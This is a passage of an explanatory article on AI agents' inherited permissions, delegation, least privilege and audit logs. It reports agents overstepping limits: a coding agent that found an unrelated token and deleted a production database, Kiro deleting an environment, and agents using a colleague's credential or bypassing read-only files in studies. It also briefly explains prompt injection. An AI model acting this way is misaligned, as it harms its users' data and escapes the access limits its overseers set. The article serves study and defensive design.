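# Security risks of AI agents from inherited permissions and mixed audit logs

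## What an AI agent is allowed to do, and how computers decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, meaning other software such as a database, mailbox or payment system. It is designed to work without a person approving every step. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a job, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber-security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

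An AI agent can open a customer's file only because a person or organisation gave it a login, a key or an account. This borrowed authority creates security risks even when the agent isn't malicious. An agent often has permission to do far more than its current task needs, so it can do damage by mistake. Someone who lacks a permission can sometimes get an agent that has it to act on their behalf. Afterwards, the records may not show for whom the agent was acting. Most of the ideas that explain these risks are older than language models and come from the study of access control, which is about how a computer system decides who may do what.

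### How a tool call becomes an action

Suppose that Dana, a purchasing clerk, asks an agent to summarise ten invoices. The language model inside the agent produces only text, so it cannot open the invoices itself. A separate program, the host, acts on that text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work in a cycle. The host shows the model a definition of each available tool. The model then writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives the values to use with it. The host carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model picks its next step. For Dana's task, the model might call a tool named `read_invoice` with the value `4471`, receive the invoice, and then call the tool again for the next one.

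Many agents exchange these messages in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (2026). A host can ask a tool server for a list of its tools, and the server returns each tool's name and a plain-language description. The specification's example is a weather tool named `get_weather`. A sample call that the project published in July 2026 contains the name of a tool, `search`, one value, the query "otters", and the name and version of the calling program. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created for the protocol in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

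Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose wording leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

A tool call also involves more parties than a click in an ordinary application. Dana asked for the summary, the model chose the action, the host program holds the login needed to carry it out, and the accounting system receives the request. Surapani and colleagues see this separation as the central difficulty. Older access rules were designed for programs that act for one known user who wants that particular thing done, but an agent's request may be several steps removed from anything the user typed.

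### Who is asking, and may they do this?

The accounting system still has to decide whether to let the request through. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), picture this decision as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard must know who may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove who they are. Authentication checks the visitor's identity, and authorization checks whether that visitor may do what they ask.

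In access control, the visitor is called a principal. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and is "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system", which means that whoever holds a permission answers for its use. This definition is easy to apply when Dana is at her own keyboard. For agents, a wider definition is more useful, close to the one that Surapani and colleagues adopt: a principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority or responsibility counts in deciding whether to allow an action. Dana, her employer, the agent, and any further agent that it starts are all principals.

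A principal proves its identity, or its right to something, with a credential such as a password, key or token. Programs need credentials too, and a program often has its own account, called a service account. The job that backs up a database every night might run under one. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional service account runs stable code against resources its owners fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses among tools as it goes, and what it has just read influences its next choice. Spare permissions are therefore riskier for an agent. If the backup job's account could also delete customer records, that would be poor practice, but it would cause no harm in normal running because none of the job's code deletes customer records. An agent has no fixed list of steps, so it might do anything that its tools and its account's permissions allow.

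### Tokens and scopes

The crudest way to let a program reach a person's data is to give it the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, and it gains overly broad access to the person's data for as long as the password lasts. The person can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. The OAuth standard replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents limited permission for a limited time.

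In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server issues a token to the printing service, which never sees her password. OAuth also lets a program obtain a token on its own behalf under a prior arrangement, which suits a service account.

A token's scope limits what its holder may do. It is a list of strings, such as `files.read` or `email.send`, whose meaning the issuing server defines. Scopes tend to be coarse. Surapani and colleagues observe that `email.send` does not specify the recipient or the task, and `files.read` does not specify which documents the task concerns. Similarly, an `invoices.read` scope would cover every invoice in the accounting system, although Dana asked about ten.

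Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without further proof. The program attaches the token to each request. If the server accepts the token, this shows that the sender had it, and little else. The request looks the same whether it comes from the intended program, a thief, or the intended program doing something its user never asked for.

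The error codes in the same standard separate authentication from authorization. If a token has expired or been revoked, the server should return code 401 with the label "invalid_token". If the token is valid but the action needs more permission than the token carries, the server should return code 403 with "insufficient_scope". No code covers the situation that matters most with agents, in which the token is valid and its scope is wide enough, but nobody entitled to decide wanted the action. The server cannot detect this from the token. The model's decision to make the call doesn't establish that the action is authorized, either. As Surapani and colleagues put it, "the model proposes", and some other part of the system has to decide.

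### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience with systems whose protections users had repeatedly bypassed. Least privilege and complete mediation apply most directly to agents.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason given for it is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the rule is useful even when there is no attacker. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege and need to be examined. The rule is still standard. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies it both to users and to "processes acting on behalf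 of users".

An agent's job is harder to define than the backup program's, which has stayed the same for years. The agent's job changes with each request, and nobody knows in advance which tools and files the next request will require. The easy solution is to grant the agent everything it might need over a month, but this gives it more access than it needs on any given day.

Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Because of this rule, Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how relying on earlier checks could go wrong with an agent that handles customer-support tickets. In its scenario, the organisation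 grants broad access when the agent starts up. An attacker later takes over one component, and the agent, still relying on stored permission decisions, calls account-management functions that should have required a fresh check every time.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every request against its list of permissions, while least privilege governs what is on that list. A system can follow one rule and break the other. If an agent's account has permission to approve payments, an accounting system that checks every request will still let every approval through. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, but may turn out to be acceptable.

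### What an audit log records

Systems usually record the requests they allow. NIST's glossary defines an audit log as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations. NIST's catalogue calls for each record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of the individuals, subjects or objects involved. An entry for the reading of invoice 4471 might give the time, the address of the accounting system, the operation "read", the result "success", and the account that made the request.

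People mostly consult the log after the event. NIST wants organisations to choose what they log and how long they keep it so that the log can support incident investigations. Its glossary describes an *audit trail* as a record of who has accessed a system and what operations they performed. The identifier in a log entry can belong to a user or a process, and both are involved when an agent acts on someone's behalf.

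Logging a breach protects less than preventing one. Saltzer and Schroeder compared a mechanism that only records a breach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. They doubted this would work as well on computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record.

### Dana and the invoice agent

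Dana may read invoices, draft payments, and read and send her own mail. Her employer does not let her approve payments or change suppliers' bank details. Many organisations divide work this way so that one person acting alone has less opportunity to abuse their position. NIST calls this practice separation of duties.

The company gave the invoice agent that Dana uses a service account, though the agent could have run under her own login. The account has the permissions somebody thought invoice work would require.

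| Permission | Dana | Invoice agent's service account | Today's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Ten invoices only |
| Draft payments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approve payments | No | Yes | No |
| Edit suppliers' bank details | No | Yes | No |
| Read and send Dana's mail | Yes | No | No |

The task needs only one of the account's four permissions, and only for ten invoices. Dana lacks two of the others, which together are enough to change where a supplier's money goes and then approve the payment. The company had deliberately kept her from being able to do this. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a similar case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. The organisation grants this access to reduce friction and reviews the permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.

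Dana asks the agent to summarise ten invoices, and it starts reading. What else can it do? If it does something else, is it acting for Dana, the company, or whoever wrote the text on one of the invoices? And if an accountant opens the log next month to trace a payment, what will it show?

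## Inherited permissions: acting as a person or for a person

What the invoice agent can do besides reading ten invoices depends on which credential it presents to the accounting system. Dana's employer could arrange this in four ways, each giving the same agent different powers under the same instructions. The agent's effective permissions are everything it can do with the credentials it can use, whether or not anyone wants it to. Its inherited permissions are those it has because of the account, creator or parent agent it runs under, rather than because its task needs them.

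We can treat permissions as sets. Let U be what the user may do, A what the organisation permits the agent or its account to do, and T what the task requires. These are the three columns of the earlier table. In the invoice example, U includes Dana's mail but not payment approvals, A includes payment approvals but not her mail, and T includes only reading ten invoices. U ∩ A is everything that is in both U and A.

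### Four ways to give an agent authority

In impersonation, the agent uses Dana's own credential. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, gives the usual definition: within some defined context, the impersonator receives all the rights of the other principal, and nobody on the receiving end can tell the two apart. The agent's effective permissions are therefore U. It can send mail as Dana, even though summarising invoices doesn't require it. It cannot approve a payment, because Dana can't. U is an upper limit, because the standard also allows an impersonator's rights to be narrower in scope or time, or good for a single use, so an agent might pass for Dana while holding only some of her rights.

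With a shared service account, the effective permissions are A, no matter who is asking. The agent can no longer reach Dana's mail, but it can approve payments. If she tells it to approve the payment for invoice 4471, the accounting system lets the request through because it comes from an account that may approve payments. Dana has then used a permission that her employer deliberately withheld from her, without stealing a password and possibly without knowing that she was breaking a rule.

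The company could instead give the agent its own identity and permissions. Microsoft, which offers such identities in its Entra directory service, argues that older account types suit agents poorly. Application accounts are designed for long-lived programs with a known owner, whereas an automated workflow might create and destroy an agent thousands of times a day. Accounts for people come with passwords, mailboxes and a place in the company hierarchy. The effective permissions are still A, but A now applies to only one agent, so an administrator can limit it to reading invoices without breaking other programs that might otherwise share the account.

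The result still doesn't depend on who the user is. A receptionist who is not allowed to open invoices could get a summary of them by messaging the agent. Giving the agent its own identity works best when there is no user, as when an agent checks for duplicate invoices every night. The right limit is then A ∩ T, because there is no U.

In delegation, the agent acts for Dana under a credential that identifies both of them, so the accounting system can check the permissions of both. Jones and colleagues describe the agent in this case as keeping its own identity and acting as Dana's representative, with some of her rights. Microsoft's developer guide *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines the effective permission as the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do. In Microsoft's example, an application with permission to read all files, working for a user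 called Tom, can read only the files that Tom could already open. That limit does not apply if an administrator grants an application similar access in its own right, with no user involved.

For Dana, U ∩ A contains only reading invoices and drafting payments. It excludes mail, which isn't on the agent's list, and approvals, which aren't on Dana's.

| Arrangement | Whom the accounting system sees | Effective permissions | What the agent can do beyond today's task |
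|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana | U | Read other invoices, draft payments, read and send Dana's mail |
| Shared service account | The account | A | Read other invoices, draft and approve payments, edit bank details |
| Identity of its own | This agent | A, set for this agent | Read other invoices, if its list contains only reading |
| Delegation | This agent and Dana | U ∩ A | Read other invoices, draft payments |
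| Safe target | This agent and Dana | U ∩ A ∩ T | Nothing |

Which row applies depends on whether the receiving system can identify both the agent and the user, and vendors' terms are not a reliable guide to this. Microsoft describes an "on-behalf-of" flow in which the agent performs actions as if the user were performing them, which sounds like impersonation. But Microsoft also states that in Foundry, its service for building agents, the on-behalf-of flow produces a token carrying both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions.

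The safe target needs all three sets, even though it equals T in the example. If Dana asked the agent to pay the ten invoices, the task would require the approval permission. The service account has that permission, and only U would exclude it from the target. A matters where the organisation wants to deny a program something it allows a person. Microsoft, for example, blocks a set of high-risk permissions for agents outright.

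The formula must also be extended when an agent serves several people at once, as in a group chat. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will read its output. If Dana and the receptionist share a channel, an agent that answers there should use only what both of them may see. South adds that no popular protocol supports agents shared this way.

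### How inherited permissions grow

The table describes a single day, but the agent's permissions tend to expand over time, often without any decision that looks like giving it more power. Suppose the agent summarises invoices under Dana's login, and the company promotes her to a job in which she approves payments. The agent can immediately approve payments too, because it has no separate list of permissions, and nobody had to consider whether it should be able to.

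New connections also add to an agent's permissions. Suppose the agent keeps its service account for the accounting system, and Dana then connects the agent to her mailbox so it can find invoices sent as attachments. It now holds two credentials, and its effective permissions are everything in U or A, not the overlap. It can change a supplier's bank details, approve a payment, and write to the supplier as Dana to explain the change. Neither Dana nor the service account could do all of that alone.

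Microsoft (2026) lists ten misconfigurations that its security staff see in organisations' agents, and the list shows how such connections accumulate. Some Model Context Protocol tools are active by default. People copy others from one agent to the next, or leave them running when they are no longer needed. Old permissions also persist. An agent that nobody has used for weeks can still take requests if someone published it, and an agent whose owner has left the organisation may keep reading data with no one responsible for it.

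Sharing an agent can expand a user's access even more. Suppose that Priya, a finance manager who may approve payments, builds an invoice agent, connects it with her own login and shares it with the department. Microsoft calls this author authentication and warns that "every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions". The agent impersonates Priya no matter who is using it, like a shared service account with a manager's powers. Because its effective permissions are Priya's, Dana can approve payments through it, and the accounting system will treat each approval as Priya's.

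Builders choose this setup because it is convenient during testing or is a tool's default, and it stays in place when they publish the agent. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little code, now normally uses the credentials of the person making the request. It warns builders who change this but doesn't stop them. In another of Microsoft's examples, someone on a support team connects a help-desk agent to a customer database and turns off the login requirement because they expect only colleagues to use it. That simple agent has more than half of the ten faults.

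Microsoft gives no figures for how often each fault occurs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) summarises a survey in which nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, and only 18% based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. These are respondents' judgements, and the survey did not compare the access agents had with the access they needed.

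### "Speaks for", "quoting" and "for"

In the early 1990s, researchers led from Digital Equipment Corporation formalized the difference between acting as Dana and acting for her. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a theory and a system the researchers built on it, and *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops the logic in full. Their standard case is a person who logs in to a workstation, which then requests that person's files from a remote server. The server receives messages only from a machine and has to determine how far to treat them as the person's own. An accounting system that receives a tool call is in much the same position.

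The basic statement in the logic has the form *X says s*, where X is a principal and s is a request, such as "approve payment 88". For each request, the server has an access list of the principals it trusts on that request.

The strongest relation is "speaks for", written ⇒. If Agent ⇒ Dana, then whenever the agent says s, the server may proceed as though Dana says s. The agent can therefore access anything whose access list includes Dana. This is impersonation with no limit of scope or time. Dana can set this up herself, because the logic lets any principal allow another to speak for it. Lampson and colleagues advise doing so only if you trust the recipient with that authority as much as you trust yourself.

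"Quoting", written with a vertical bar, is much weaker. *(Agent | Dana) says s* means that the agent says that Dana says s. Dana may not have said s, because the agent "could be mistaken or lying". A service account that adds the note "requested by Dana" to each request is quoting her. The accounting system has good evidence that the account sent the message, but its only evidence that Dana requested it is the note. A language model is more likely to be mistaken than lying. For example, it might treat a sentence on an invoice as something Dana wanted.

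"For" combines quoting with proof of delegation. Dana first issues a signed statement that when the agent quotes her, it may act as the compound principal *Agent for Dana*:

Dana says ((Agent | Dana) ⇒ (Agent for Dana))

The agent then accepts by making the same statement on its side. Lampson and colleagues require both steps because a request from *Agent for Dana* draws on the authority of both Dana and the agent, and a program should not add its own authority to someone else's by accident. After that, the agent can make requests without asking Dana each time. In their system, the delegation lapses after about 30 minutes unless Dana's side renews it.

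A request made for Dana is thus different evidence from a request made by her. "Dana says approve payment 88" means the server can treat the approval as her own. "Agent for Dana says approve payment 88" means Dana delegated to the agent at some earlier time, and the agent now reports this as her wish. The agent can report her wish wrongly even if the delegation is genuine. The server can allow for this only if it sees the compound principal. It could then, for example, accept payment drafts from *Agent for Dana* but payment approvals only from an authorised person. Partly for this reason, South recommends that agents use delegated authority instead of impersonation.

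The access lists, not the logic, determine what *Agent for Dana* may do. Abadi and colleagues conclude that "the meaning of delegation is a matter of policy or convention". U ∩ A is one such cautious policy, but no theorem requires it. In their examples, a machine acting for a user can have fewer permissions than the user, or more. A file server might refuse to give a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even though the user may read them. It could also let a trusted machine read a program that the user may run but not read, on the assumption that the machine will run the program and never display it.

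An invoice agent could have a similar exception that lets it check a new supplier against a confidential list of suspected frauds and tell Dana only whether there was a match. This check is useful, but U ∩ A would forbid it. The exception is justified only if the agent can be trusted not to reveal the list. That trust is harder to justify for a language model, because the list becomes part of the text from which the model writes its answer.

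The theory can also express the task. A principal may adopt a role that reduces its powers, and it cannot use the role to regain its full powers. Dana could delegate as *Dana as invoice-reader*, so the agent acts as *Agent for (Dana as invoice-reader)*. If the access lists give that role only the ten invoices, the result is U ∩ A ∩ T. Abadi and colleagues prefer to limit delegations with roles, but someone still has to define the role and write the lists.

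### Should an assistant have all its user's rights?

There is some merit in letting an assistant do whatever Dana can do, if she wants that. She is already entitled to everything in U, and she is responsible for what happens under her name. An assistant that has to stop whenever a task takes an unexpected turn is also less useful. An agent limited to U can never give Dana a power she lacks, so the rule against clerks approving payments still holds. In that respect, impersonation is safer than the shared service account.

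Responsibility determines who answers for damage after it happens, but it does not limit the damage. Dana is allowed to write to every supplier the company has, but she writes to none of them while she goes through ten invoices. People leave most of their permissions unused at any given moment and use their own judgement to decide when to use the rest. An agent with all of U has all those permissions ready to use while it reads text that strangers wrote.

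People with full rights often reduce them for their own protection. Abadi and colleagues note that managers of Unix systems typically work under an ordinary identity and take up their special powers only when they need them, "in order to avoid costly mistakes", although nobody doubts that they are entitled to those powers and responsible for using them. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, extend the point to agents, arguing that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority because alignment is a property of the model, while authority depends on the setting in which an organisation deploys it. This is a design argument without measured results. They also observe that when an agent uses a person's credential, later logs cannot distinguish its actions from that person's. This weakens the appeal to responsibility, since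 Dana would have to answer for actions that she could not show were the agent's.

One drawback of narrowing an agent's permissions is the extra setup work. In Foundry, Microsoft lets all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity, so that developers can experiment without configuring permissions for each agent. Publishing an agent gives it a separate identity that doesn't carry over the earlier permissions. Someone has to assign them again, and Microsoft lists missing assignments as a common reason why an agent's tools fail.

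Other problems appear once people start using the agent. Suppose Dana reads the summary and asks the agent to query one invoice with the supplier. If the agent can only read ten invoices, it must either fail or ask her for permission to send the message. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as the number of agents grows, and warns that users will start approving them by reflex, after which the requests no longer protect anyone.

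The company can keep the agent away from Dana's mail and from payment approvals by comparing two lists drawn up in advance, without making the summary worse. Narrowing U ∩ A down to T is harder, because the task changes with each request and Dana described it only in one English sentence.

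## Harm without an attacker

Unlike the nightly backup job, an agent might use a permission that its task doesn't need, for example because deleting something looks like a way to finish the job. Serious damage therefore doesn't require bad intentions, and the argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can do whatever its usable credentials permit.
2. Instructions do not reliably limit which of the permitted actions it picks.
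3. The credentials permit destructive actions that the task does not need.
4. An agent can therefore cause serious harm even if no person is malicious and the agent isn't either.

The claim about credentials follows from the definition of effective permissions. Organisations differ in whether those permissions allow destructive actions, and an administrator can often find out by reading the access lists. The claim about instructions is that forbidding an action still leaves some chance that the agent will take it if its credentials allow, even if agents usually follow instructions. This claim needs evidence from real agents.

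Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature of the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. A prompt injection may have hijacked it, or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The other two reasons involve no bad intent. An overeager agent tries to help but takes a step the user would not have approved. An agent can also misjudge what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for one used only for testing. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

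### Do instructions keep an agent to its task?

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 500 harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and `.env.old`, a file holding the only copy of the passwords for a live database. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In one run, Claude Code deleted everything. It had completed the task, so a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have passed it.

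Each request came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user consented to. In a paired comparison on Claude Code, the agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. This is good evidence that instructions can work, but people rarely write out the limits of a request, and Dana's one sentence about ten invoices contains no such statement. Qu and colleagues also suspect that an agent given the statement matches its actions against the text rather than working out the limits itself. If so, the statement would help less with anything it leaves out. Their scenarios all contain a trap, so 17.1% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday work.

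The product around the model mattered even more than the wording. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

An explicit prohibition restrains some models but not others. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user and supply the tool results from there. In one scenario, the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. All three models they tested sometimes got around the protection. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited this, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing it entirely, while Kimi K3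 still did it in some sessions. A prohibition may also weaken as a session goes on. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), which draws on 4,416 trials with simulated tools, reports that agents in long sessions follow prohibitions less reliably but keep following rules that require an action.

Agents can take harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid. In a cyber-security test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. No agent broke out of its test environment, and the institute found no resulting harm.

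### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that Amazon's engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would.

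Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon traced the problem to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a user takes on for certain work) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless someone changes that setting.

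The two accounts still agree that a customer service was interrupted in December and that the permissions in use were broader than they should have been. Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved but called this a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. This is consistent with the report that the engineers had worked without a second approval.

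Amazon and the newspaper disagree about whether the agent was a cause of the first outage. The newspaper also reported a second AI-related outage, but Amazon denied that it had affected AWS. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

The incident therefore supports the claims about credentials with evidence that both sides accept. Somebody's role permitted a change that took a service down, and Amazon says the role was too broad. The incident provides much less evidence about instructions. The report that the agent decided to delete the environment comes from anonymous sources, and neither side has said what the engineers told Kiro to do or whether they told it to leave anything alone.

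### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations and customers. On April 25, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database the previous afternoon. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) also dates the deletion to April 24. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

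By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that would let it do so, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume, which held the production data, was deleted in nine seconds.

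Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea that it could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited powers, but Abdelwahab says that customers could create tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab says that these tokens restrict where the holder can act, but he doesn't say that they restrict which operations it can perform, so a token for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's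 data.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway kept a customer's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, according to Crane, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. PocketOS restored its service from that copy and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to April 27 and describes the data as apparently restored in full. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested,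 although PocketOS's customers went a weekend without their records.

Railway has confirmed the request, the token's reach, the immediate deletion and the recovery. Other details come from Crane's account, including the staging task, the unrelated file, the nine seconds and the agent's rules. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

Crane also published the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume, which he called its confession. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible but false explanation afterwards. The rules it quoted are more informative. One forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them.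 The agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface, not git, so the rule, read literally, didn't apply. Another rule told the agent never to guess, which covers almost any mistake but doesn't specify which actions to avoid, and neither rule could stop Railway from accepting the token.

### Credentials an agent was given and credentials it can find

An agent's *granted* credentials are those that someone set it up to use. Its *reachable* credentials are all those it can find and use from where it runs, including tokens in old files and passwords in the settings of other programs. In the Kiro case, the agent apparently worked with the engineer's own permissions. In the PocketOS case, the domain token was reachable but not granted, because nobody had set up the agent to use it.

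An agent's effective permissions are the combined permissions of every credential it can reach. Suppose Dana's employer gives the invoice agent a new account that can only read ten invoices. If the agent can also read a file on the same machine where an administrator has left a token for the accounting system, it can still use that token to approve payments. A review of the agent's account wouldn't reveal this, because the account has exactly the permissions it should. The accounting system would accept the approvals as valid, because a bearer token works for whoever holds it.

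Anthropic's incident log contains a case that began much like the one at PocketOS. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and, Anthropic says, began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens without asking anyone. To test for this behavior, Lim and Neo asked an agent to upload code and propose it for inclusion in a project, made the agent's own credential fail, and left a named colleague's working credential in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model, and did so most often when running on DeepSeek V4 Pro. These rates apply only when an agent's own credential has failed and another is close at hand, and nobody has measured how often that happens in ordinary work.

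An agent that picks up a token this way hasn't defeated any security control. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes agents that break out of their containment from agents that use access they already have to go beyond their task. Stronger containment would stop the first kind, but it would have helped against an agent like the one at PocketOS only if it had kept the file with the token out of the agent's reach.

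### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon objects that a person with the same role could have caused the same interruption. In a close parallel on Railway's support forum, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The customer was trying to fix a conflict between two volumes, used the same `volumeDelete` request, and lost production data. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, the website where people manage their services. Railway extended the recovery period to requests like this one after the PocketOS deletion.

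Amazon is therefore right that the permissions were a cause, and that correcting them protects against people as well as agents. This supports the argument that harm needs no malice. But if the *Financial Times* account is accurate, the agent was also a cause, because the interruption required both a role that allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro's decision to delete it. Amazon gave a similar explanation for a later series of incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about them originally mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes", and that this reference was gone before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that it was caused by a user error which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far.

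An agent may be more likely than a person to cause such harm because it can find a token and look up a command before anyone has read its first message. A person who already had both could delete a volume just as fast. But a person in the PocketOS agent's position would first have had to find the token and look up the command, and in that time they might have reconsidered, or a colleague might have asked what they were doing.

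Agents also take more actions than people do, and one decision can affect many targets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked the commands. A person could write a script to do the same thing, but would probably notice how many pods it would affect.

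Missing peer review matters more when an agent does the work. An engineer who changes a production system without a second approval has at least considered the change, but if the engineer lets an agent make it unattended, nobody may have. Kiro asks for authorization by default, which puts one person back in the process, although Anthropic found that users of its own coding agent approve 97% of such requests.

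People also look for workarounds, and many have borrowed a colleague's password. They usually know that this is against the rules and that they may have to explain themselves. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. This is the impression of a company that had some reason to emphasise the agent's part, because its own product had just deleted a customer's data on request. The experiments do show agents working around obstacles, but neither Qu and colleagues nor Lim and Neo gave people the same tasks for comparison. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if each action is no more likely to be a mistake, the total harm could still rise because agents act more often.

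### An expected-loss example

A rough calculation separates the effect of a better model from the effect of narrower permissions. The expected loss per day is:

actions per day × error rate × share of errors that reach something destructive × cost of each such error

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes two errors a day. Most errors are harmless, such as opening the wrong file, but one in 1,000 deletes or damages something important, at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × 0.001 × $50,000, or $100 a day.

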